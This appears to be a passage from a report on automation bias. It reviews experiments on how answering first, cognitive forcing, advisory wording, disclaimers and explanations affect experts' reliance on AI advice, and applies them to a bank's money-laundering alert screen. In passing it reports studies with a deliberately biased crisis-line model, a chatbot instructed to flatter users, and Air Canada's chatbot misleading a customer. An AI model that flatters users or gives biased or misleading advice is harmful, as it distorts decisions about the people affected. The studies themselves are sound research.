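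Every radiologist saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so the table doesn't show how they would have done alone. They would surely have misread a few of the 12 anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the results show how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how they use a deployed product. A product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use long. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but a radiologist who had stopped expecting them might catch a smaller share.

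In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI findings, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

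Professional experience seems to reduce the influence of a wrong recommendation, contrary to what Benk and Miller inferred from puzzle-solvers, though it doesn't reliably eliminate it. For a bank, this matters most if junior analysts review each alert first. They are the most likely to follow the tool's recommendation, and an alert they close may never reach anyone more senior.

### Who should go first?

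In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven followed the usual order and saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The flag had an effect beyond the information behind it. The software put a red triangle beside every finding it rated at 60% confidence or higher, so findings just above and just below that cut-off differed very little except for the triangle. At the cut-off, the chance that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the group that saw the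 AI from the start and by 11 points in the group that answered first. The second group had given nearly all its answers before any triangle appeared, so most of its jump must come from something else. The difference between the two jumps, about 13 points, is a fair estimate of the triangle's effect. A bank that colours every score above some cut-off red should expect a similar jump at the cut-off.

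Answering first protected the radiologists from the AI's mistakes mainly by leading them to ignore it. After seeing its recommendations, they changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. On findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, those who saw the AI at once were right 96% of the time when it was right and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for those who answered first. Showing the AI at once thus raised accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. The sample was small and these differences are within the margin of error, but if they hold, showing the AI at once gives more correct answers overall whenever it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

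The AI's flags influenced radiologists much less when findings needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of these flagged findings in one order and 65% in the other. Answering first didn't take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But those who answered first found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Once they had committed to an answer, they seem to have attributed disagreements to mistakes by the AI.

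Doctors in a more recent trial were much more willing to change their minds. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could consult the model from the start. The other answered first, and the model then compared its assessment with theirs and criticised both. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the model came second and 85% when it came first. The last two scores did not differ significantly.

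In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physicians saw the model's opinion. These physicians may have revised so much more than the veterinary radiologists because they saw a specific account of where they and the model differed, whereas the radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage. However, physicians who saw the model's opinion first still did 8.9 percentage points better on the same decisions. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the model's answers, so their trial shows that the physicians benefited from good advice but provides little evidence about whether they would have caught bad advice.

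The trial also exposed a problem that older tools did not have, which is that the user's own view can influence the model's analysis. Physicians in the answer-first group pasted their assessment into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, but Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that its analysis leaned towards what the physician had written. Similarly, an analyst who types "looks like a club treasurer" and gets agreement may take it for a second opinion when it partly repeats her own. The bank can prevent this by running the model before she answers and hiding the result until she has, which is safer than asking the model to ignore what she wrote.

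Answering before seeing the tool's recommendation is harder when there is little time. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians simulated cases of badly injured children. The clinicians had about two minutes to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some cases came with no AI, some with a running summary of the patient's condition, and some with the summary followed by a recommendation on each of the two treatments. Nine of the twelve recommendations prepared for each clinician were right. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no AI. They were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

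The two kinds of display did not differ significantly from each other either, so we can't conclude that evidence without a recommendation doesn't work. The recommendation itself can't easily explain the whole improvement, because it appeared only at the end of the briefing, when most clinicians had already made up their minds. Of 306 decisions that came with a correct recommendation, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15. In about a third of the 306, they had moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared.

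These clinicians mostly reached their own answer before looking at the tool's recommendation, although nobody had planned it that way. Some liked having a check on their thinking, and twelve ignored the recommendations. Several worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation that stayed in the patient's record. A bank analyst has the same reason to worry, since an examiner who reopens a closed alert can see that the tool recommended escalating it.

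For the bank, the better-supported choice is to show the analyst the payments in each alert first, ask for a provisional answer, and then show the recommendation with the specific facts on which the two differ. This combines the protection that Fogliato and colleagues found with the readiness to revise that Everett and colleagues found. Nobody has tested the combination on financial alerts. If the tool is very accurate and errors in either direction are about equally harmful, showing the recommendation at once may still produce more correct decisions.

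### Cognitive forcing

Recording an answer first is an example of *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes the user think before accepting an output. The idea came from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the obvious diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI tools in an online experiment with 199 participants.

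Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants worked without it. Others saw its suggestion immediately with an explanation, or with an explanation and a confidence figure when it was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs: they could click to see the suggestion, they had to answer before seeing it, or they waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image.

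When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. Forcing designs, which showed the suggestion only after a click, a delay or the person's own first answer, cut this to 48%. The share who found the right ingredient despite the wrong suggestion rose from 8% to 27%, compared with 49% for people with no AI on the same meals. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

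Across all the meals, participants found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that forcing lowered success from roughly 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. People became more sceptical of the tool in general but only slightly better at judging when to doubt it.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they trusted and liked them a little less, though not significantly so. Across the experiment, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A bank that chooses its alert screen by asking analysts which one they prefer could easily pick the one that makes them most likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

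Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire on how much people enjoy effortful thinking to check who benefited from forcing. Forcing helped both those who enjoy it and those who don't to identify the right ingredient. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, forcing raised accuracy when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking, but had no significant effect on the rest (3% to 6%). This suggests that forcing may not help the reviewers who need it most.

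Miller regards cognitive forcing as an improvement that doesn't solve the main problem, because the tool delays its recommendation but still gives reasons only for that recommendation.

Users of language models may now have to check a plan and several pages of text. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a model-written plan and draft, and planted an error in three of the plans. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to name an assumption behind a step of the plan, some had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, some did both, and some only clicked "proceed".

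People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. The difference was significant compared with people who answered the "what if" question, but not compared with those who just clicked "proceed". Doing both exercises was no better than doing one. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so preference was a poor guide, as in the meal experiment. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the simple comparison but the least accurate in a regression that adjusts for differences between participants. A reversed code in the regression would explain this conflict, since the regression also reverses which tasks were hard. Until someone resolves the conflict, the finding is a weak basis for a design.

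*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The interventions they tested helped in seven experiments, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices. Most also took participants through the decision in stages, so their results may not carry over to a screen that shows the recommendation from the start.

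### Requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement

Many systems let users agree with a recommendation in one click but make them explain an override. The extra work discourages disagreement. If an explanation takes four minutes, an analyst with a mild doubt about a recommendation to escalate will often decide not to raise it at the end of the day. Asking for reasons either way removes that difference in effort. It also leaves as much evidence of a careless agreement in the record as of a careless override.

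Requiring a reason for every decision still takes much more time than requiring one only for overrides. If the analyst agrees with the tool on 95 of 100 alerts, writing reasons for her overrides takes 20 minutes, while writing them for every decision takes 400. A bank that adds this step without adding staff in effect pushes its analysts to write quickly.

At the bank, most of the decisions that lack written reasons are closures. A report needs a narrative, although the tool may have drafted it, but an analyst who agrees with the tool's recommendation to close an alert may not have to write anything. A wrong closure is also the error least likely to be discovered. If the bank can require reasons for only some agreements, it should start with agreements to close alerts.

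Professionals tend to dislike such steps. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists objected to a tool that made them justify certain decisions, because it added to their work. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, which supports asking for reasons. But filling in a box may not make users feel accountable, and none of the experiments above tested whether writing a reason for agreeing makes people catch more errors.

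Habit is the main danger. When a question almost never changes the outcome, users soon learn the quickest way to dismiss it. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 review of the roles that people give to language models, notes findings that forcing steps can even worsen automation bias, and mentions physicians' "alert fatigue". The experiments could hardly have detected this, because participants in the meal study answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes and those in the writing study completed five tasks in an hour. An analyst who handles 20 alerts a day would see the same box more than 4,000 times a year. By the second month she will be entering a stock sentence or pasting in the tool's own narrative as her reason for agreeing with it.

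A question is harder to answer by rote when its answer depends on the case. An analyst can answer "Why do you agree?" with a stock sentence, but to answer "Which payment fits your conclusion least?" she has to open the list of payments and choose one. She also has to look for evidence against her own view, as the most successful trainees in Rudolph's study did. The bank could ask the question on one alert in ten, chosen at random, which would cut the 400 minutes to about 40. Random selection is important because if the question appeared only when the tool was unsure, analysts would soon assume they didn't need to check the other alerts.

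## Does wording an output as advice leave the conclusion to the expert?

Rewording the output adds almost no time to each alert, whereas making the analyst answer first or give reasons does, so rewording is the change a bank or its software vendor is most likely to make. *Advisory framing* means wording and layout that present an output as input to a judgement rather than as the conclusion. The term covers several different changes, some with much better evidence than others. Describing the case instead of naming an action can make a difference, but politer verbs and general warnings seem to do little.

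### One alert in six forms

Take the customer with 97 counterparties again. The tool can present the same output in any of these forms:

| Form | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Escalate this alert." |
| Instruction with a disclaimer | "Escalate this alert. AI can make mistakes." |
| Softer verb | "You may want to consider escalating this alert." |
| List of options | "Options to consider: escalate, keep monitoring." |
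| Descriptive flag | "Flagged for a pattern common in mule accounts." |
| Field that only the expert can fill | Empty boxes for the conclusion and its grounds |

The first three forms all give the analyst the same conclusion. The list makes her choose between two, but it still steers her away from "benign" by leaving it out. The flag describes the customer and leaves her to decide whether the pattern is reason to suspect crime. The flag is still a one-sided assessment, whereas a hypothesis-driven design would also show her the evidence against the mule explanation. The empty boxes determine who enters the conclusion, and a bank can combine them with any of the other forms. Words such as "probably" express how confident the tool is, which is a separate matter.

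### Flags and instructions on a crisis line

The best evidence for flags comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 438 clinicians in the US and Canada and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The summaries randomly varied in whether they described the man as Black or white and whether they mentioned that he was Muslim, so a consistent difference in the responses would reflect his identity rather than his behaviour.

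Some participants had no AI advice. The others saw the output of one of two language models. One model was fair, and the researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train the other to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some of these participants saw the output as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw it as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured medical help, the instruction group saw a recommendation to send it and the flag group saw no flag.

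Without AI, neither clinicians nor lay people showed any detectable bias. With instructions from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. The ratios for lay people were 1.55 and 1.72. An odds ratio of 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of a police call to about 40%. With flags from the same biased model, none of the four ratios differed significantly from 1.

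That doesn't quite prove that flags remove the bias. With flags, the clinicians' ratio for Black men was 1.12, but its 95% confidence interval (0.76 to 1.65) includes the 1.54 found with instructions. Flags and instructions differ much more clearly in how much people followed the model. The next table shows the odds of a police call when the model suggested one, relative to when it did not.

| | Fair model, instruction | Fair model, flag | Biased model, instruction | Biased model, flag |
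|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.82 | 0.87 (not significant) |
| Lay people | 2.87 | 1.18 (not significant) | 3.82 | 0.99 (not significant) |

Clinicians given flags kept to their own judgement when the model was biased and still made some use of it when it was fair. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have disregarded the biased model because it suggested calling the police unreasonably often. Lay people given flags did not detectably respond to either model.

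The flag also seems to have weakened the fair model's influence on clinicians, from 2.74 to 1.57. If the fair model's suggestions were good, these clinicians lost part of the benefit, much as people do with cognitive forcing. The experiment can't show whether the protection was worth that loss, because it measured differences in how participants treated groups of men and did not score each decision as right or wrong.

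The flag and the instruction differed in content as well as tone. The flag described a risk and left the clinician to decide whether it justified calling the police. Unlike the instruction, it also never explicitly recommended medical help. Either difference could explain the result, so a bank should not expect the same effect from replacing "should" with "may".

Office policy can turn a descriptive flag back into an instruction. Adam and colleagues point out that some systems used in decisions about releasing defendants before trial attach a recommended action to each risk score. If a bank's procedures require analysts to escalate every alert flagged for money mule activity, analysts can't decide against escalating, even when the flag only describes the activity.

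### How physicians adapted weak advice on sepsis

A more recent experiment with doctors found no such advantage for less prescriptive advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors decide how much fluid to give these patients and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI model used the outcomes of 100 similar patients to estimate the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressors. In the records of 6,928 patients, the model's choices were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' choices overall, but not in several kinds of complex case.

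The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians between four and six complex cases each, with AI advice on all but one. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments. Five specialists had rated every treatment beforehand, and a choice counted as optimal if it had their highest rating. One group of physicians saw the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death. Another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw up to three options to avoid.

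| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format differed significantly from unaided work, though the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). It led to significantly better decisions than showing options to avoid. The single recommendation was the most direct of the three formats and produced the best decisions, even though the recommended treatment was optimal less than a third of the time.

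Sivaraman and colleagues explain this by what they call advice adaptation. They placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and counted how often physicians chose the recommended treatment, one next to it, or one further away. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This increase did not depend significantly on whether the advice was good, so some physicians did follow bad advice.

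Other physicians seem to have improved on the advice. When the advice was poor, 38.8% of physicians chose a treatment neighbouring the recommended one, compared with 25.5% without AI. When the advice was good, 21.3% did, compared with 48.7% without AI, presumably because more physicians moved to the recommended treatment itself. In the cases with poor advice, the neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than the distant ones, so a physician who accepted the recommended fluids but changed the vasopressors could end up with the best plan.

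In one case, a woman had low blood pressure and a kidney infection. Physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to choose a plan that made the vasopressor depend on her response to fluid. The model could not have recommended this plan, because its 12 options included no conditional treatments.

This kind of adaptation works when the advice is wrong but close to the best treatment. If the model had recommended a treatment on the far side of the grid from the best one, moving towards it would have made decisions worse. The evidence for adaptation is also indirect. The researchers added the analysis after collecting the data, and they compared groups of physicians without recording what each had planned before seeing the advice.

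But the physicians' comments support it. One wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient", because it felt as though someone was judging the decision. Seven said the advice made them think harder or re-evaluate the case, and five of them had seen the single recommendation.

The longer lists didn't have this effect. Physicians who saw options to consider chose the listed treatments more often, whether the list was good or poor. Some found it frustrating to get conflicting suggestions with similar estimated risks. Of those who saw options to avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do.

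### Why did the two experiments differ?

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compared different things. Adam and colleagues compared "you should" with a flag. In the sepsis experiment, even the single recommendation was gently worded, as "a treatment plan you may want to consider". It therefore shows how the number and type of suggestions affect physicians when the wording is gentle, but it does not test whether a firm instruction would have left them equally free to adapt.

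The models also made different kinds of error. The sepsis model's poor advice still contained useful information about the patient, so moving partway towards it could help. The biased hotline model's extra suggestions to call the police were based on the man's race or religion, so the best response was to ignore them. The hotline also offered only two choices, so a clinician who half agreed with the model could not compromise, whereas a physician choosing among 16 treatments could accept part of a recommendation.

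Task difficulty probably mattered too. Unaided hotline participants showed no bias, so on that measure a biased model could only make them worse. Unaided physicians missed the optimal treatment more than half the time, so anything that made them reconsider had a good chance of helping. The physicians were also working within their own specialty, and 78% rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis. Whether to call the police is not strictly a medical decision, so the hotline clinicians had less relevant expertise to weigh against the model's advice.

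An analyst at the bank who half agrees with "escalate" can choose "keep monitoring", but this compromise may not improve the decision the way a neighbouring treatment often did for sepsis. If the payments already give the bank reason to suspect a crime, it has to report them, and further monitoring only delays the report. Partial acceptance is more useful when the analyst writes the report, because she can keep the tool's count of 97 counterparties and reject its inference that the customer is a money mule.

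The form should therefore depend on how the model tends to fail. If a bank suspects that its model unfairly targets certain nationalities, the hotline experiment is more relevant, and a flag is safer than an instruction. If the model is fair but imprecise on complicated cases, a single, gently worded recommendation may do no harm. But the sepsis physicians spent a median of 106 seconds on each case, and an analyst with only a few seconds can't adapt a recommendation.

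### Softer verbs

Softening the verb in a recommendation does not change the action it recommends. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) tested three wordings of the same advice in an experiment with 52,465 job seekers, run with the French public employment service. Automated messages suggested other occupations or, for some people who were pessimistic about their prospects, searching harder and aiming for better-paid jobs. Each message either gave direct advice, such as "You could broaden your job search", described what similar job seekers did, or warned of a common misjudgement, such as underestimating the wages on offer.

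The wording made very little difference. Among the pessimistic job seekers, the message about searching harder added 0.88 hours of searching a week when worded as direct advice, 0.95 as a description of other people's behaviour and 0.86 as a warning. Crépon and colleagues also found no significant differences between the wordings on other outcomes and concluded that a recommendation's content matters much more than its presentation.

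The direct version already said "could", so the study did not compare an order with a suggestion. The readers were also deciding about their own lives, whereas the analyst is accountable for a decision about someone else.

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, used a task closer to a regulated decision. He asked 750 lay people to act as recruiters and decide which candidates to interview, with the help of an AI forecast. Some saw the forecast as a chance of success (say, 80%), some as a chance of failure (20%), and some as both. The framing made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the AI. However, fewer than half of the participants passed both attention checks, so many may hardly have noticed the wording.

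### Disclaimers

The evidence that general disclaimers work is weak. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice when an AI tool gives a plausible but false answer. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. In one of the studies, a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, the standard warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

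A disclaimer did better in one experiment, but only on one of two tasks. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the US law-school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be right or wrong, and answered again. Some also saw a permanent notice encouraging them to check the advice. The notice improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the jars. One plausible reason is that people can recheck an argument but can't count beans they can't see. If so, a disclaimer on a bank alert might help an analyst who can see the payments, but not one who sees only a score.

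Bo and co-authors also tested advice that implied an answer and left participants to work it out. This made participants better at sticking with their own correct answers on both tasks, but they took significantly longer. None of the other results on appropriate reliance favoured this kind of advice. Across the experiment, people often became more confident after wrongly following or wrongly rejecting advice.

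Warnings can also change what people think of a tool without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A more explicit banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. This warning slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably make people less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

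People may find it harder to discount flattery about their own quarrels than a recommendation about a stranger's bank account. But the students in Skitka's study showed a similar gap between attitude and behaviour with their flight aid.

More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. If a bank's records show that its model often mistakes sports club treasurers for money mules, the bank could tell the analyst this. She would then know what to check, whereas the warning "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every alert.

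### Can the design match the label?

Critics of advisory labels can argue that they mainly protect the vendor. If a bank fails to report a money launderer, the vendor can say that it only offered advice, and the bank can blame the analyst who accepted it. Meanwhile, the vendor may advertise the tool as reliable, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that such marketing encourages users to assume someone has already checked the output. They cite DoNotPay, which had to pay $193,000 to settle US charges that it claimed, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

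There is good evidence that people treat AI advice as more than one input among many. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. The advice was usually wrong, yet people became more confident and gave more incorrect answers. Rewarding accuracy made them seek the advice less and withhold judgement somewhat more, but still far less often than people without AI. For the analyst, "I don't know" might mean asking the customer's branch for documents before deciding. An answer on the screen could make her less likely to ask, even if it is labelled "advice".

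A label gives the organisation using the tool only limited protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case described by Blanchard and colleagues, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-invented citations without checking them. These cases should worry the analyst, because a warning on her screen makes it easier to argue that she should have checked the output. How much weight regulators give to her signature is a separate legal question.

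The critics are right about labels, but the bank can still design a tool that has no more authority than its label implies. It should first check what happens if the analyst does nothing. If the software escalates the alert automatically after a week, its output is a decision that she can veto, whatever the screen calls it. The bank should also check what happens when she disagrees, since a target like naviHealth's can turn advice into an instruction.

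If the bank wants the output to serve as advice, it should show what the tool found in the payments and give the three outcomes equally prominent buttons, with none preselected. Closing an alert should take no more paperwork than escalating it, and overrides should not count against the analyst in her performance review. The boxes for her conclusion and grounds should start empty, and the software should be unable to fill them in.

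Those boxes are not enough by themselves. Everyone in the hotline experiment made the final choice themselves, and people given instructions still followed the biased model. An analyst can copy the word "escalate" into an empty box almost as easily as she can click a button. The box for her grounds is more useful, as long as the screen doesn't also offer a drafted narrative to paste in.

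## Do explanations and citations help experts catch wrong outputs?

Explanations tend to make people more confident without making them much better at spotting errors. In theory, an analyst who sees a tool's reasons for recommending "escalate" should notice if they are bad and reject the recommendation, but most experiments have found otherwise. Explanations help more when they let people check an output with much less effort than it would take to do the task themselves.

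### What do the tools display?

The most common explanation of a risk score is a *feature attribution*, which divides the score among the facts the model used. Suppose a model gives the average customer a score of 10 out of 100 and the customer with 97 counterparties a score of 60. It would give that customer 30 based on the counterparties alone and 20 based on the payments to nine countries alone. SHAP, the most widely used method, adds the facts in every possible order and averages each fact's effect on the score.

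| Order | Effect of 97 counterparties | Effect of nine countries |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparties first | +20 (10 to 30) | +30 (30 to 60) |
| Countries first | +40 (20 to 60) | +10 (10 to 20) |
| Average | +30 | +20 |

The screen would list "97 counterparties: +30" and "nine countries: +20", which together raise the score from 10 to 60. The list only describes how the model reached its score, and a sports club treasurer with 97 counterparties could get the same +30.

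An attribution can, however, expose an input that the model should not use. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes the money-mule system that the Singapore bank OCBC runs. Of the system's about 280 inputs, the customer's age had the most influence on average, and older customers tended to score higher. An analyst who sees "age" at the top of the list can ask whether it is a fair ground for suspicion, whereas the Dutch benefits official had no such chance to question the use of nationality.

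Attributions are also easy to misread. The same paper reports that low account activity reduced the risk score, then concludes that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule, which seems backwards. If the people who built the system can make this mistake, an analyst with a long queue can too.

Tools offer other kinds of explanation. Some show *similar past cases*, earlier customers whose data most resemble the current customer's. Image-reading tools often overlay a *heatmap* on the parts of a scan that most influenced the output. A *citation* links a statement to a document or record, and a *narrative* gives the reasons in prose.

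### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

The evidence closest to the bank analyst's work comes from two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts. They reviewed real purchases that an online retailer's model could neither clear nor reject with confidence.

Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first gave the analysts only the transaction data, then added the model's score, and finally added the six facts that had most influenced the score, identified with three attribution methods (SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter). Half of the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with the score and an explanation. They took about 60 seconds per purchase with the data alone and 43 to 50 seconds in the other conditions. Explanations thus seemed to restore much of the accuracy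 lost when the score was added, though their advantage over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test in a setting closer to the analysts' real job. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, and used 500 purchases in each condition. They also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing randomly chosen facts and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

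The study's main measure was the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. Under the study's assumptions, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, and declining a legitimate $100 purchase costs it $80 on average, because some customers pay another way and most come back.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per purchase | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases declined |
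|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 49% | 19% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% | 12% |
| Data, score and a real explanation (three methods) | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 | 38–41% | 8–12% |
| Data, score and random facts | 9.0% | 56 | 39% | 10% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62 | 30% | 10% |

Real explanations did not significantly change the revenue lost compared with the score alone, and they did no better than random or irrelevant ones. They also made the analysts slower and more confident. The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations as poor information, but made much the same decisions with them.

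The score saved an average of 28 seconds per purchase, but about 22 of those seconds came from analysts escalating fewer purchases to get help. The averages include 600 seconds for each escalation, and the score cut escalations from 5.9% of purchases to 2.2%. Analysts caught no more fraud with the score than without it.

The experiments by Jesus and colleagues and by Amarasinghe and colleagues conflict more over the model's score than over explanations. The score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the studies' different conclusions to study design, and they describe the earlier experiment as finding that explanations significantly improved accuracy. Jesus and colleagues, however, reported no significant gain from explanations over the score alone.

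The artificial fraud rate explains part of the confusion. In the first experiment, the analysts caught 36% of the fraud and declined 16% of legitimate purchases when they had only the data. With explanations, they caught less fraud (26% to 31%) but also declined fewer legitimate purchases (10% to 13%). Data alone gives higher accuracy when half the purchases are fraudulent. When 15% are fraudulent, the ranking reverses, and the same rates give an accuracy of 77% with data alone and 78% to 80% with explanations. A bank that tests its alert screen on an artificially balanced set of cases could easily choose the wrong screen.

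The fraud rate doesn't explain why results were worse with the score in the first experiment, since the same calculation gives 72% with the score, still below the figure for data alone. That experiment used only 200 purchases in that condition, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

Explanations may also have made the analysts demand more evidence before declining a purchase. In the second experiment, their criterion (c) works out to about 0.60 with the score alone and 0.71 to 0.85 with real explanations. Participants in Benk and Miller's puzzle experiment shifted in the opposite direction. One possible reason is that the fraud analysts' screen marked every fact that lowered the score in green, which also gave them grounds for approving. But the analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order, and the drop in fraud caught was not significant, so the shift could have other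 causes. There were also only three analysts, too few to represent their profession.

### Do explanations expose a biased model?

An explanation might still be useful if it revealed that a model was wrong for a systematic reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, reported that each clinician saw nine cases, and that 226 received explanations with the AI's outputs while 231 did not.

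In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and by 4.4 points with a heatmap. The study also tested models trained to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover, even though the highlighted areas showed the models relying on features such as bone density instead of the lungs.

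To use the clue in the heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the bright patch lay outside the lungs, infer that the model had used the wrong evidence, and then discard a diagnosis that could still have been correct. She also had other evidence, such as the patient's history, which offered a more familiar way to reach a diagnosis.

Heatmaps add little even when the model is good. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the further gain was not significant.

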